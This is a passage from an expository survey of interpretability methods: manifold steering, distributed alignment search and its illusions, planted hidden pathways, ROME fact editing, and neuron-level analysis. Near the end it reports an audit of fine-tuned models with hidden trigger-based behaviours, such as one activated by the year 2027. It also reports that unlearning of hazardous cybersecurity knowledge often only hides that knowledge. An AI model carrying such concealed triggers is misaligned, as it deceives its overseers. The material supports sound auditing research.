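Adding a multiple of d moves the activation in a straight line, which for some concepts leaves the region where the model's activations normally lie. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. The straight line from Monday to Thursday passes about 0.22 from the centre, and its midpoint is between 0.8 and 1.2 from every day. Ordinary prompts about weekdays may never produce an activation there. The shorter path around the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

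Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested both routes in Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026). They used questions whose answers were weekdays, months, letters or ages, such as "What is four days after Monday?" For each answer, they averaged the activations at layer 28, then fitted a smooth curve (a one-dimensional manifold) through the averages. They fitted a second curve through the model's usual output probabilities.

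Both routes start at the average activation for one answer, h₀, and end at the average for another, h₁. The straight route is

h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

where t runs from 0 to 1. The curved route changes the position along the fitted curve at a steady rate instead. At 50 points on each route, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the model's activation and recorded its output.

On the curved route, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in order. On the straight route, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle, unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single answer. Averaged over the four tasks, outputs on the curved route stayed about 2.8 times closer to the model's usual outputs than those on the straight route. For weekdays, this distance totalled 0.34 on the curved route and 0.93 on the straight one.

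They also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. The resulting paths were closer to the fitted curve than a straight line was, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. The search covered only the 32 dimensions in which the activations vary most, which made the curve easier to recover. The result is still decent evidence that the curve's shape matters to the model's computation.

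The two routes end at the same activation, so following the curve makes no difference if the only goal is the answer "Thursday". The route matters for partial changes, and perhaps for ordinary steering, where researchers choose α by trial and can easily land in an unnatural region. All four concepts have an obvious order, and it is unclear what curve, if any, politeness would follow.

In another task, the model learned a 5 × 5 grid of words from the prompt alone. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a curved surface to its activations and found that moving along one coordinate of the surface changed the row or the column while hardly affecting the other. Moving along straight lines did not give this control. For concepts like these, the whole curve or surface seems to have a consistent effect, and a single direction only approximates it locally.

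## Interventions that succeed through a mechanism the model does not normally use

Deletion and steering test a feature that someone has already found. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead uses the effect of an intervention to find the feature. This makes it good at finding directions that control the output, but the search does not favour the mechanism the model normally uses over any other that works.

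### How distributed alignment search works

A researcher starts with a hypothesis about a variable that the model computes, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. DAS then looks for a direction d that carries this variable:

1. Run the model on a source prompt ("The keys near the cabinet") and a target prompt ("The key near the cabinet"), and record the activations hₛ and hₜ at a chosen layer and token.
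2. Make an interchange intervention along d, which gives the edited activation h′.
3. Run the remaining layers on h′. If d carries the variable, the model should now continue with "are" instead of "is".
4. Adjust d by gradient descent to lower the loss −log P(predicted answer | h′), leaving the model's own weights alone.
5. Repeat over many pairs of prompts, then test d on new pairs.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy on the new pairs. If a variable needs several dimensions, DAS learns a rotation of the whole activation space and swaps k of the rotated coordinates. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which applies DAS to pronouns, notes that researchers must search for k by hand, though a variant called Boundless DAS learns it.

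DAS allows only linear maps, so it avoids the worst of the problem Sutter and colleagues identified, in which a flexible enough map can match any algorithm to any network. But intervening on even a single direction can give a misleading result.

### How a swap can switch on a silent unit

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny network to show how this happens. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values and returns x again:

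h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The input affects the output through h₃. The value h₁ also tracks the input perfectly, but it has no effect on the output. The value h₂ is always zero on real inputs, although changing it would strongly affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ causally disconnected and h₂ dormant.

Suppose the target input is 1 and the source input is 5, so a successful swap should change the output from 1 to 5.

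| Direction swapped | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ alone | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ alone | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ alone | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Sum of h₁ and h₂, scaled to length one | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the direction is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The source scores 5/√2 on it and the target scores 1/√2, so the swap adds 4/√2 times the direction, which is (2, 2, 0). The scores differ only because of h₁, but the swap affects the output only through h₂, which no real input changes. Accuracy alone does not distinguish this direction from h₃.

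### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 small, using the name task from the deletion experiments, in which the model has to end a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. The model does this partly by representing whether the repeated name came first or second. They used DAS to find a direction for this variable at the last token of the prompt, both in the residual stream after layer 8, which carries the information, and in the hidden activation of the layer 8 MLP block, which earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task.

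They then swapped activations between sentences with the names in opposite orders. The table gives the average drop in the correct name's logit lead over the other name. A drop above 100% means that the model, on average, gives the wrong name the higher logit, which is the intended result. The "part read downstream" excludes any component in directions that don't affect the next step. For the residual stream, the next step is the three attention heads that do most of the name copying.

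| What they swapped | MLP block: drop in lead | MLP block: answers flipped | Residual stream: drop in lead | Residual stream: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part read downstream | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Only the part not read downstream | 0% | 0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| The entire activation | −8% | 0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

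The residual-stream direction behaves as a component should. It keeps most of its effect when its unread part is removed, and swapping the entire activation has a similar effect. In the MLP block, swapping a single direction cuts the lead almost in half, but swapping the entire activation, which includes that direction, slightly increases the lead.

Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions in most MLP blocks between two parts of a model that communicate through the residual stream. The block receives the feature as part of its input, so some direction in its hidden activation will track the feature. Its output matrix can write to nearly any direction in the residual stream, so some other hidden direction will affect later parts of the model that use the feature. The sum of these two directions both tracks the feature and affects those later parts. In GPT-2, at least three quarters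 of the dimensions in the hidden activation are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on the block's output. They found an effective direction even after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They mainly object that good explanations also fail the test. In the tiny network, h₃ is clearly the right answer, but its direction, (0, 0, 1), also has an unread part. Its read part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along that vector changes the output only from 1 to 1.8, a change 20% as large as the full effect.

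This figure depends on leaving the shortened vector at its new length, but the test that Makelov and colleagues describe uses a direction of length one. If the vector is rescaled to length one, the hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so h₃ keeps its full effect. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss worse, but it removes the loss. The test still can't separate the two directions in the tiny network, because the misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling. The network has only one output, so every direction that affects it has the same read part. The example therefore can't show whether the test works, although the test did separate the two directions in GPT-2.

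Their broader point is sound, because real activations vary in directions that later layers ignore, so even a faithful direction can include a part that those layers don't use. Which directions count as faithful also depends on the choice of coordinates. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the tiny network's hidden layer puts the misleading direction in the role of h₃. They argue that real models limit this choice because MLP blocks and attention heads are separate components with different functions.

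Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. They see an accuracy of 4% as a failure to find anything, since DAS reached about 85% in their own work on another model. They point out that a change in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would halve the logit lead without changing any behaviour. But GPT-2's average lead on this task is about 3.5 logits, or odds of roughly 33 to 1. Losing 46.7% of that lead reduces the odds to about 6 to 1, a substantial change for one direction in one block.

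Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts in GPT-2 XL, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A direction trained on one pair only has to produce one answer, and they would expect many directions to do that. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, where the test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates.

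The two sides later came closer to agreement. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS and co-wrote the reply, is also an author of the conference version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). It adds that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset, and recommends searching in bottlenecks such as the residual stream. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and also chooses subspaces by how independent they are of each other rather than by the size of their effect.

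Much of the remaining disagreement is about words. Wu and colleagues correctly treat the MLP direction as a fact about the network's geometry, but it is weak evidence that GPT-2 uses the block to track name order, because swapping the whole block does not have the intended effect. The block could contain two real signals that cancel out, but this seems the less likely explanation because a suitable direction exists even with random weights.

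### Most interventions produce unusual activations

The problem also affects methods other than DAS. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) compared natural activations with those produced by mean-difference vectors, SAE reconstructions and Boundless DAS. All three shifted the distribution by more than the difference between two natural samples.

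Swapping coordinates between activations almost inevitably produces some activations that the model would not produce naturally. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates will eventually produce such points unless the natural activations fill a box aligned with the coordinates.

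An unusual activation can be harmless. If the change lies only in directions that don't affect any later layer, the rest of the computation stays the same. The change is also harmless if later layers depend only on a value's sign and the intervention changes only its size.

The harmful case needs a unit that natural inputs leave off. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, a network answers "A" if any of three units is active, and one of the three computes

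ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The sum inside the ReLU is 0, 0, −1 and −2, so this unit is inactive for all four. The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the sum is 0.5. The unit switches on and the network answers "A" as intended, but the two units that normally produce this answer are both off. With the second class B activation, the same vector produces "A" through one of the usual units. So a single steering vector can work through the usual units on one input and through a normally inactive unit on another.

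A hidden pathway can also do damage that a test misses. In an extension of the example, the newly active unit makes the network more likely to give a third answer, "C", but only in certain contexts. A researcher who tested only other contexts would see no side effect.

Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS that keeps the edited activations close to natural ones with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the shift away from natural activations without lowering accuracy. They stress that a smaller shift doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive, and they had no general way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones.

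### Planting hidden pathways on purpose

Researchers need cases whose answer they already know to test whether anything can distinguish interventions that work through a model's normal mechanism from those that work through another. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created such cases by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations.

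They used two main tasks. In the agreement task, the model has to continue phrases like "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". In the gender task, it has to continue phrases like "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Each planted unit computes

a = ReLU(u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP block and u is a chosen direction. The threshold b is slightly higher than the largest value of u·x on any prompt in the benchmark, so the unit is silent on all of them and the model's answers don't change. An intervention that pushes x further than usual along u can switch it on.

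Each configuration had 24 such units, in one of four types:

- Silent pathways are new units that write directly to the output.
- Hijacking pathways drive one existing neuron.
- Distributed pathways drive 64 existing neurons.
- In-range pathways drive 128 existing neurons but keep each one within its natural range, so only the combination is unusual.

For every intervention, Liu and Chen reran the model with the planted pathways switched off. They counted an intervention as a wrong-mechanism success if it had produced the intended answer and the answer flipped back in the rerun.

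### Distance from normal activations is a poor warning sign

An obvious check is to measure how far the edited activation lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen tried the distance to the nearest natural activation and to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest (local PCA). They scored each check by the probability that it ranks a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine success, so guessing would score 0.5.

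On the gender task, both distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, and neither scored above 0.62 on either task. Successes through the wrong mechanism were often closer to natural activations than successes through the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. When they included failed interventions, the same distances did better than chance at flagging heavy use of the pathways, but the distances don't reliably show which mechanism produced a success.

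Their own test looks at what happens downstream. It records the range of each later MLP neuron on natural prompts with the same answer, ignoring the most extreme 0.1% at each end. It then repeats the intervention while clamping every neuron to its range, and computes

hidden-pathway contribution = logit lead lost through clamping / typical natural lead

with negative values set to zero. If an intervention gives "she" a lead of 3 logits, clamping turns this into a deficit of 2, and the typical natural lead is 4, the contribution is 5/4, or 1.25. A harmless change that later neurons ignore has a contribution of zero.

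The table gives average scores for picking out interventions that succeed through the wrong mechanism. "Visible" covers the silent, hijacking and distributed pathways, which push individual neurons out of range. The last column is for a variant that first moves the later activations onto a surface fitted through similar natural activations.

| Model and task | Nearest-neighbour distance, all types | Clamping, visible | Clamping, in-range | Variant, in-range |
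|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, gender | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, agreement | 0.37–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.47–0.53 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.54–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
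| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.20–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The high scores for visible pathways are less impressive than they look, because a planted silent unit has a natural range of exactly zero. Clamping therefore switches it off, which is nearly how Liu and Chen defined a wrong-mechanism success. They describe the visible types as a sanity check and the in-range type as the informative test. Clamping mostly does much worse on the in-range type. The variant helps in the larger models, except on Qwen's gender task.

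The scores are also somewhat unstable. When Liu and Chen pooled all the successes on GPT-2's gender task instead of averaging over configurations, clamping scored only 0.68 to 0.77 on visible pathways. When they repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics card, its score fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

### DAS takes the shortcut

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on the models with planted pathways. The table shows the share of successful DAS interventions in which those pathways supplied more than half of the answer's logit lead.

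| Model | Gender, visible | Gender, in-range | Agreement, visible | Agreement, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90–95% | 17% | 0–7% | 7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 16% | 17–26% | 18% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 6% | 46–47% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 25% | 47–76% | 38% |

On the gender task, 81% to 100% of the successes went through visible pathways. The shares were lower on the agreement task, where the model's own signal is strong. The planted pathways were also strong by design, since pushing a single unit one standard deviation past its natural limit changed the logit lead by about 3. The experiment therefore shows that DAS tends to use an easy shortcut when one exists, but it doesn't show that ordinary models contain such shortcuts.

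Training a direction on the unmodified model did not prevent this problem either. Liu and Chen applied such directions to the models with visible pathways, at strengths up to four times the natural difference between prompts. Between 31% and 77% of the successful gender interventions depended mainly on those pathways. This is a reason to be careful with strong steering.

A restricted version of the search excluded the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model and the 32 directions along which activations vary most. These directions carry most of the genuine signal, so DAS should have failed without them. On the gender task with visible pathways, it still changed 8% to 26% of answers, and 76% to 100% of these changes occurred mainly through the pathways.

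Liu and Chen tested a penalty on unusual downstream activity, but only on GPT-2. It helped the unrestricted search, cutting the share of gender successes that relied on visible pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. It didn't fix the restricted search, where at least 92% of the remaining gender successes still used the visible pathways.

### What happens in unmodified models

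Liu and Chen then applied the clamping test to the original models and added the name task from the GPT-2 example above. They flagged a successful intervention if its hidden-pathway contribution was above 1, meaning that clamping removed more than a typical natural lead.

The test flagged almost no successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models. For full swaps, mean-difference vectors and DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were above the threshold in any model, and in Qwen none were. Even the restricted search, when barred only from the DAS direction and the single direction of greatest variation, had no flagged successes in Pythia-6.9B, out of 2,232 across the three tasks. This is probably because the genuine signal extends beyond the barred directions.

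In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, the test flagged 49 of the restricted search's 154 successes (32%) on the agreement task when one direction of greatest variation was barred, and 47 of 155 (30%) when four were barred. On the gender task it flagged 10 of 71 and 8 of 69, and on the task with names it flagged none. All the flagged cases came from the last token at layer 20 and involved neurons that are normally active but were outside their usual range.

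These are the best candidates so far for naturally occurring hidden pathways, but they are not confirmed. Later layers may react to the clamping itself, which would exaggerate the contribution. The cases are also rare. The restricted search changed only 6% of answers on the agreement task, so the flagged successes make up about 2% of all its attempts. With 32 directions barred, the test flagged only 2 of 55 successes.

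Despite the clean results, the original GPT-2 and Pythia models could still rely on unusual combinations of normal-looking neurons. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways but at most 2.6% of those through in-range ones. The test also misses any route that runs through attention, because it covers only MLP neurons. It checks these only at the last token and, in the two largest models, only in every second block.

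### When one direction does more than the whole activation

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares each DAS swap in unmodified models with a swap of the entire activation at the same place. The full swap involves no training, so it shows what the network itself passes on from there. In six models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters, the DAS swap had a significantly larger effect than the full swap at 16,489 of 18,221 places. In one example, swapping the entire activation at a verb produced 9% of the effect of changing the entire input, while swapping only the DAS direction produced 86%.

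Swapping an activation along one direction can change the output more than swapping the whole activation, if the rest of the swap has the opposite effect. Suppose the output is h₁ + h₂ and the source and target activations differ by (1, 0). The full swap raises the output by 1. A swap along (0.92, 0.38) adds (0.85, 0.35) to the activation and raises the output by 1.21. The extra effect comes from changing h₂, which is the same in both inputs.

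Training pushes DAS towards such directions because its usual loss keeps rewarding a larger effect. At the last activation before the output, DAS directions typically had 1.6 to 3 times the effect of changing the entire input, depending on the model. Only a normalisation step and the unembedding follow this activation, so the excess can't come from a hidden pathway in later layers. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of changing the entire input, the result was typically within about 3% of it. A surprisingly large effect is therefore neither proof of a wrong mechanism nor evidence of a cleaner feature.

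Earlier in the network, some of the excess does seem to come from a different mechanism. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the swaps while holding all later attention patterns at their original values. The full swaps lost 10% of their total effect, while DAS lost 39% of its effect and 58% of its excess over the full swaps. Much of what DAS adds depends on changes in attention that contribute little to the full swaps' effect, and Liu and Chen's test would not detect these changes. Most of the extra effects are small, though. At the 4,300 places where DAS had an effect but full swaps had no significant one, even in combination with another part of the sentence, the median DAS effect was 4% of the effect of changing the entire input.

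## Whether locating a feature helps to make lasting edits

Ablation, steering and interchange interventions change activations only during a single run, while a change to the model's weights affects every later run. If a feature is a component, locating it should help researchers make a lasting edit with a predictable scope. The edit should change the target output, carry over to paraphrases of the prompt, and leave unrelated outputs the same. Researchers have mostly tested this idea by editing facts that a model has learned.

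### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced the best-known approach in 2022. It uses causal tracing to find where a model seems to hold a fact, and then edits the weights there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate the tracing with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", for which the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923:

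1. Add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
2. Run the noised prompt again, but restore the original outputs of several adjacent MLP layers at one token.
3. Measure how much of the probability returns.
4. Repeat for other layers and tokens.

On average, restoring early and middle layers at the last token of the subject had a large effect, so Meng and colleagues edited those layers. Their method, ROME, changes a single matrix W, which turns an MLP block's hidden activation into the block's output. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) describes this as a two-step kind of fine-tuning. Gradient descent first finds an output vector v that makes the model give the new answer. If k is the hidden activation at the last token of the subject, the second step replaces W with

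W′ = W + abᵀ

where a = v − Wk and b·k = 1. The block's output for k is then Wk + a = v, as intended. For any other hidden activation x, the output changes by (b·x)a, so the scope of the edit depends on how much x overlaps with b. ROME chooses b to keep typical overlaps small. If the overlap at "Marseille" is 0.05, an edit to "Paris" adds only 5% of a there.

The edit easily carries over to paraphrases, because "Paris is located in" and "Paris is situated in" give the same activation at "Paris". For the same reason, the edit adds the same vector at "Paris" regardless of the rest of the prompt, so it can affect other facts about the city. Makelov and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which editing one fact often failed to change others that follow from it. For example, a model edited to locate the Eiffel Tower in Rome may still give its country as France.

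### Tracing barely predicts where an edit works

Hase and colleagues tested whether ROME works best in the layers that causal tracing picks out. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, completes correctly, and tried to replace each with a false one. Their main measure was the rewrite score,

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. They also scored the edit on paraphrases, and checked whether it left similar subjects alone.

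At layer 6, the usual choice for editing GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to rewrite (r = −0.13). In most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

The average rewrite score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict, and the last layer probably accounts for much of the 94.7%. But the results were similar for the other two scores, a second model, a second dataset and another localisation method. The high scores also count against the idea that an edit has to be made where the fact is located. Tracing located many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits to layers 4 to 9 could change them.

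Hase and colleagues also tested whether location matters more for other kinds of edit, by erasing facts, strengthening them, and restoring the right answer on a noised prompt, as causal tracing does. Across these variants and four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in edit success. Tracing has been more useful for choosing which token to edit at, since ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject than at others.

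### How an edit can work where the fact isn't

Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". An edit in one layer may then override what other layers contribute without changing how those layers work. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together give "France" a lead of 5 logits over "Italy". If an edit at layer 6 adds 8 logits to "Italy" and nothing else changes, "Italy" wins by 3.

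Makelov and colleagues give a more specific explanation based on hidden pathways. In their experiment on 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, swapping only the part of an MLP block's activation that lay along a trained direction often turned one fact into the other, but swapping the block's entire activation had almost no effect. This suggests that the blocks did not hold the facts.

Makelov and colleagues then proved that every such swap has an equivalent rank-one edit. A swap along a direction d adds δd to the hidden activation k, where δ is the difference between the two prompts' scores on d, so the block's output changes by δWd. Setting a = δWd in the formula for W′, again with b·k = 1, changes the output by the same amount. Unlike the swap, the edit applies at every token, but they found that the swap and the edit had nearly the same effect on the model's predictions.

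In the tiny network from the previous section, with hidden values (x, 0, x) and output weights (0, 2, 1), swapping along the misleading direction changed the output for x = 1 from 1 to 5. An edit of this kind can make that change permanent by raising the first weight from 0 to 4, since 4 × 1 + 1 = 5. The first hidden value had no effect on the output before the edit, so the edit's success is not evidence that the network was using that value. The edit also has an unwanted side effect, changing the output for x = 2 from 2 to 10. A real MLP block has thousands of dimensions, which gives ROME much more room to avoid such side effects.

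This shows that rank-one edits can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact, but not that most successful edits work this way, particularly as Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts.

### How later methods choose what to edit

Researchers still use localisation to choose edit sites. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), for example, applies it to models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. But the chosen site need not be where the model stores the fact. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) defines the "decisive layer" as the one where changing the activation most effectively steers the model towards the new answer. This is a sensible way to choose where to intervene, which Hase and colleagues distinguish from finding where the information is stored.

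*Knowledge Editing for Large Language Model with Knowledge Neuronal Ensemble* (2024) reports that locating only 200 facts, about a quarter of its dataset, gave better overall results than locating all of them. Its explanation is that models keep related facts close together. The result could also mean that the exact location doesn't matter much.

Some parts of a model are worse places to edit than others, for reasons unrelated to where information is stored. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025), which selects individual neurons to edit, avoids the later layers because arbitrary changes there can damage the model's writing.

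### Facts spread over many neurons

A fact may not have a single location. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, switched off neurons that contribute to a correct answer, and usually had to change many of them to make a model get a fact wrong. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, gives a range of 44 to 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models studied, has about 460,000 neurons, so 273 would be about 0.06% of them.

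The neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. When Shone and Dunlap intervened on the neurons that helped a model recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American author. We would expect this if the intervention disrupted neurons that supplied the name but left intact others that supplied clues such as the region and profession. In that case, no component would represent the fact itself, but the concepts that produce the answer could still be components.

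When facts share neurons, the scope of an edit is harder to control. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama that promotes the name "John" both in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Removing the neuron to suppress the first association would also weaken the second.

### What further training does to neurons and features

Fine-tuning changes the weights without targeting any particular feature, so it tests whether features keep their meaning. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the original models and found that fine-tuning reuses the functions neurons had after pretraining.

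They also tested whether this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. According to 凤凰网, Claude Opus 5.5 audited 58 models with such behaviours, three times each. It identified the behaviour in 40% of audits when it could see only the models' outputs, and in 61% when it could also steer each model along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most. Adding information about neurons raised this to 75%. One model brought up Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the test prompts mentioned that year, but the auditor with neuron information still found the behaviour all three times. These results support the claim that neurons keep useful meanings, although Claude also judged whether the answers were correct.

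Some methods also depend on SAE features persisting through fine-tuning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) applies the same SAE to a model before and after fine-tuning and looks for features whose activity has changed. It also cites a case where a steering vector at one layer reproduced the effect of fine-tuning well, as we would expect if training had mainly strengthened an existing direction.

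*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) used the same approach on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned on mathematics problems. Zeroing the SAE features that had changed most reduced the model's performance on mathematics, while zeroing random features left it high. The fine-tuned model therefore seems to use the changed features. But random features are a weak comparison, because most of them are probably inactive on mathematics problems.

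*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports less reassuring results. Across four fine-tuning tasks, activations before and after training kept a cosine similarity above 0.960, but SAE feature values diverged much more, especially in deeper layers. In one set of results, from an SAE with 262,000 entries, the similarity between feature values was about 0.90 in two layers and 0.68 in a third.

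Activations with a similarity of 0.96 can still differ substantially. If an activation has length 100 before and after training, up to 28 units of the new one can point at right angles to the old one. A probe score of 6 could therefore rise or fall by much more than 6, so stable activations don't guarantee that a probe or an SAE feature still works. A feature's activity can also change without its meaning changing. Training on mathematics should make a "mathematics" feature more active even if it still responds to the same thing. A better test would be to write descriptions of the features using the original model and score those descriptions on the fine-tuned one.

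### Removing knowledge or hiding it

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove particular knowledge and keep the rest. Shone and Dunlap tested 23 public models that had gone through unlearning for hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Some models scored close to guessing on multiple-choice questions. Yet 凤凰网 reports that 14 of the 23 still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar finding from a Microsoft Research study, that a model can pass standard tests of forgetting even when the knowledge can still be recovered.

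Such results are easier to interpret if we know how a network that never had the knowledge would behave. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) includes this comparison for small image classifiers. On handwritten digits, five approximate unlearning methods reduced accuracy on the forgotten images to zero, as did retraining the network without them. But on one measure of how much could be recovered, the five methods scored 0.84 to 0.97, closer to the original network's 0.97 than to the retrained network's 0.59. A relearning test hardly separated them, with 0.953 for the retrained network and 0.949 to 0.985 for the others. So a network that relearns something easily may not have retained it.

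Several methods try to remove knowledge by first locating the relevant features or neurons. The talk *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability* describes isolating SAE features behind an unwanted behaviour and fine-tuning the model to stop activating them. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) separates a model's parameters into parts, edits those linked to a concept such as Harry Potter, and writes the result back into the model. These changes are permanent, but if the features only correlate with the knowledge, the model may retain it in another form.

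*Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) instead leaves the original weights unchanged and adds gates that can turn down selected neurons, so removing the gates would restore the original model. It selects the neurons whose activity varies most across texts about the concept, which is a correlational criterion despite the method's name.

### Edits as evidence for the two readings

A successful edit is consistent with both readings. It may have changed a component the model already used, or it may have made the model use a direction that previously only correlated with the subject. If the feature is a component, editing should also work better at its proposed location than elsewhere. For facts in GPT-J, editing mostly doesn't work better at the layers that causal tracing identifies. But tracing only identifies groups of layers, and editing a more precisely located direction might work better.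 Success scores also don't account for the size of the edit, so an edit in the wrong layer might succeed only because it is larger.

A failed edit is also hard to interpret. Changing one neuron may leave a fact intact because dozens of others still support it. This is evidence against a single component representing that fact, but not against components representing the related concepts. The pattern of failures can be more informative. If the model gives the new answer on the edited prompt and its paraphrases but not on questions that depend on that answer, the edit probably changed one way the model reaches the answer rather than a component used for all those questions.

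## Neurons and weights as evidence about components

Researchers have to search for SAE features, probe directions and DAS directions, and then show that the network uses them. The network certainly computes with its neurons and weights, but it is less certain that anyone can say what each one does.

### Every neuron adds one fixed vector

An MLP block computes a few thousand activations, one per neuron, and multiplies them by a matrix called the down projection. This matrix has a column wᵢ for each neuron, so the block adds

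Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ

to the residual stream, where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i. A neuron therefore always adds some multiple of the same vector, which is why Shone and Dunlap describe it as a "context-gated steering vector".

Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the same unit in every analysis of that model, whatever random seed the analysis uses. Switching it off removes exactly aw from the stream, with no reconstruction error to correct for. The neuron is a causal part of the network by construction, but later layers may not use w or may cancel it, and the neuron may do so many different things that no short description covers them.

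In most recent language models, a neuron multiplies two readings of its input x:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

Here g and u are weight vectors, and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is close to z for large positive numbers and close to zero for large negative ones. This makes g·x act as a gate on u·x. If g·x = 4 and u·x = −2, the activation is about −7.9, and the neuron subtracts 7.9w from the stream. If g·x = −4 instead, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only 0.14.

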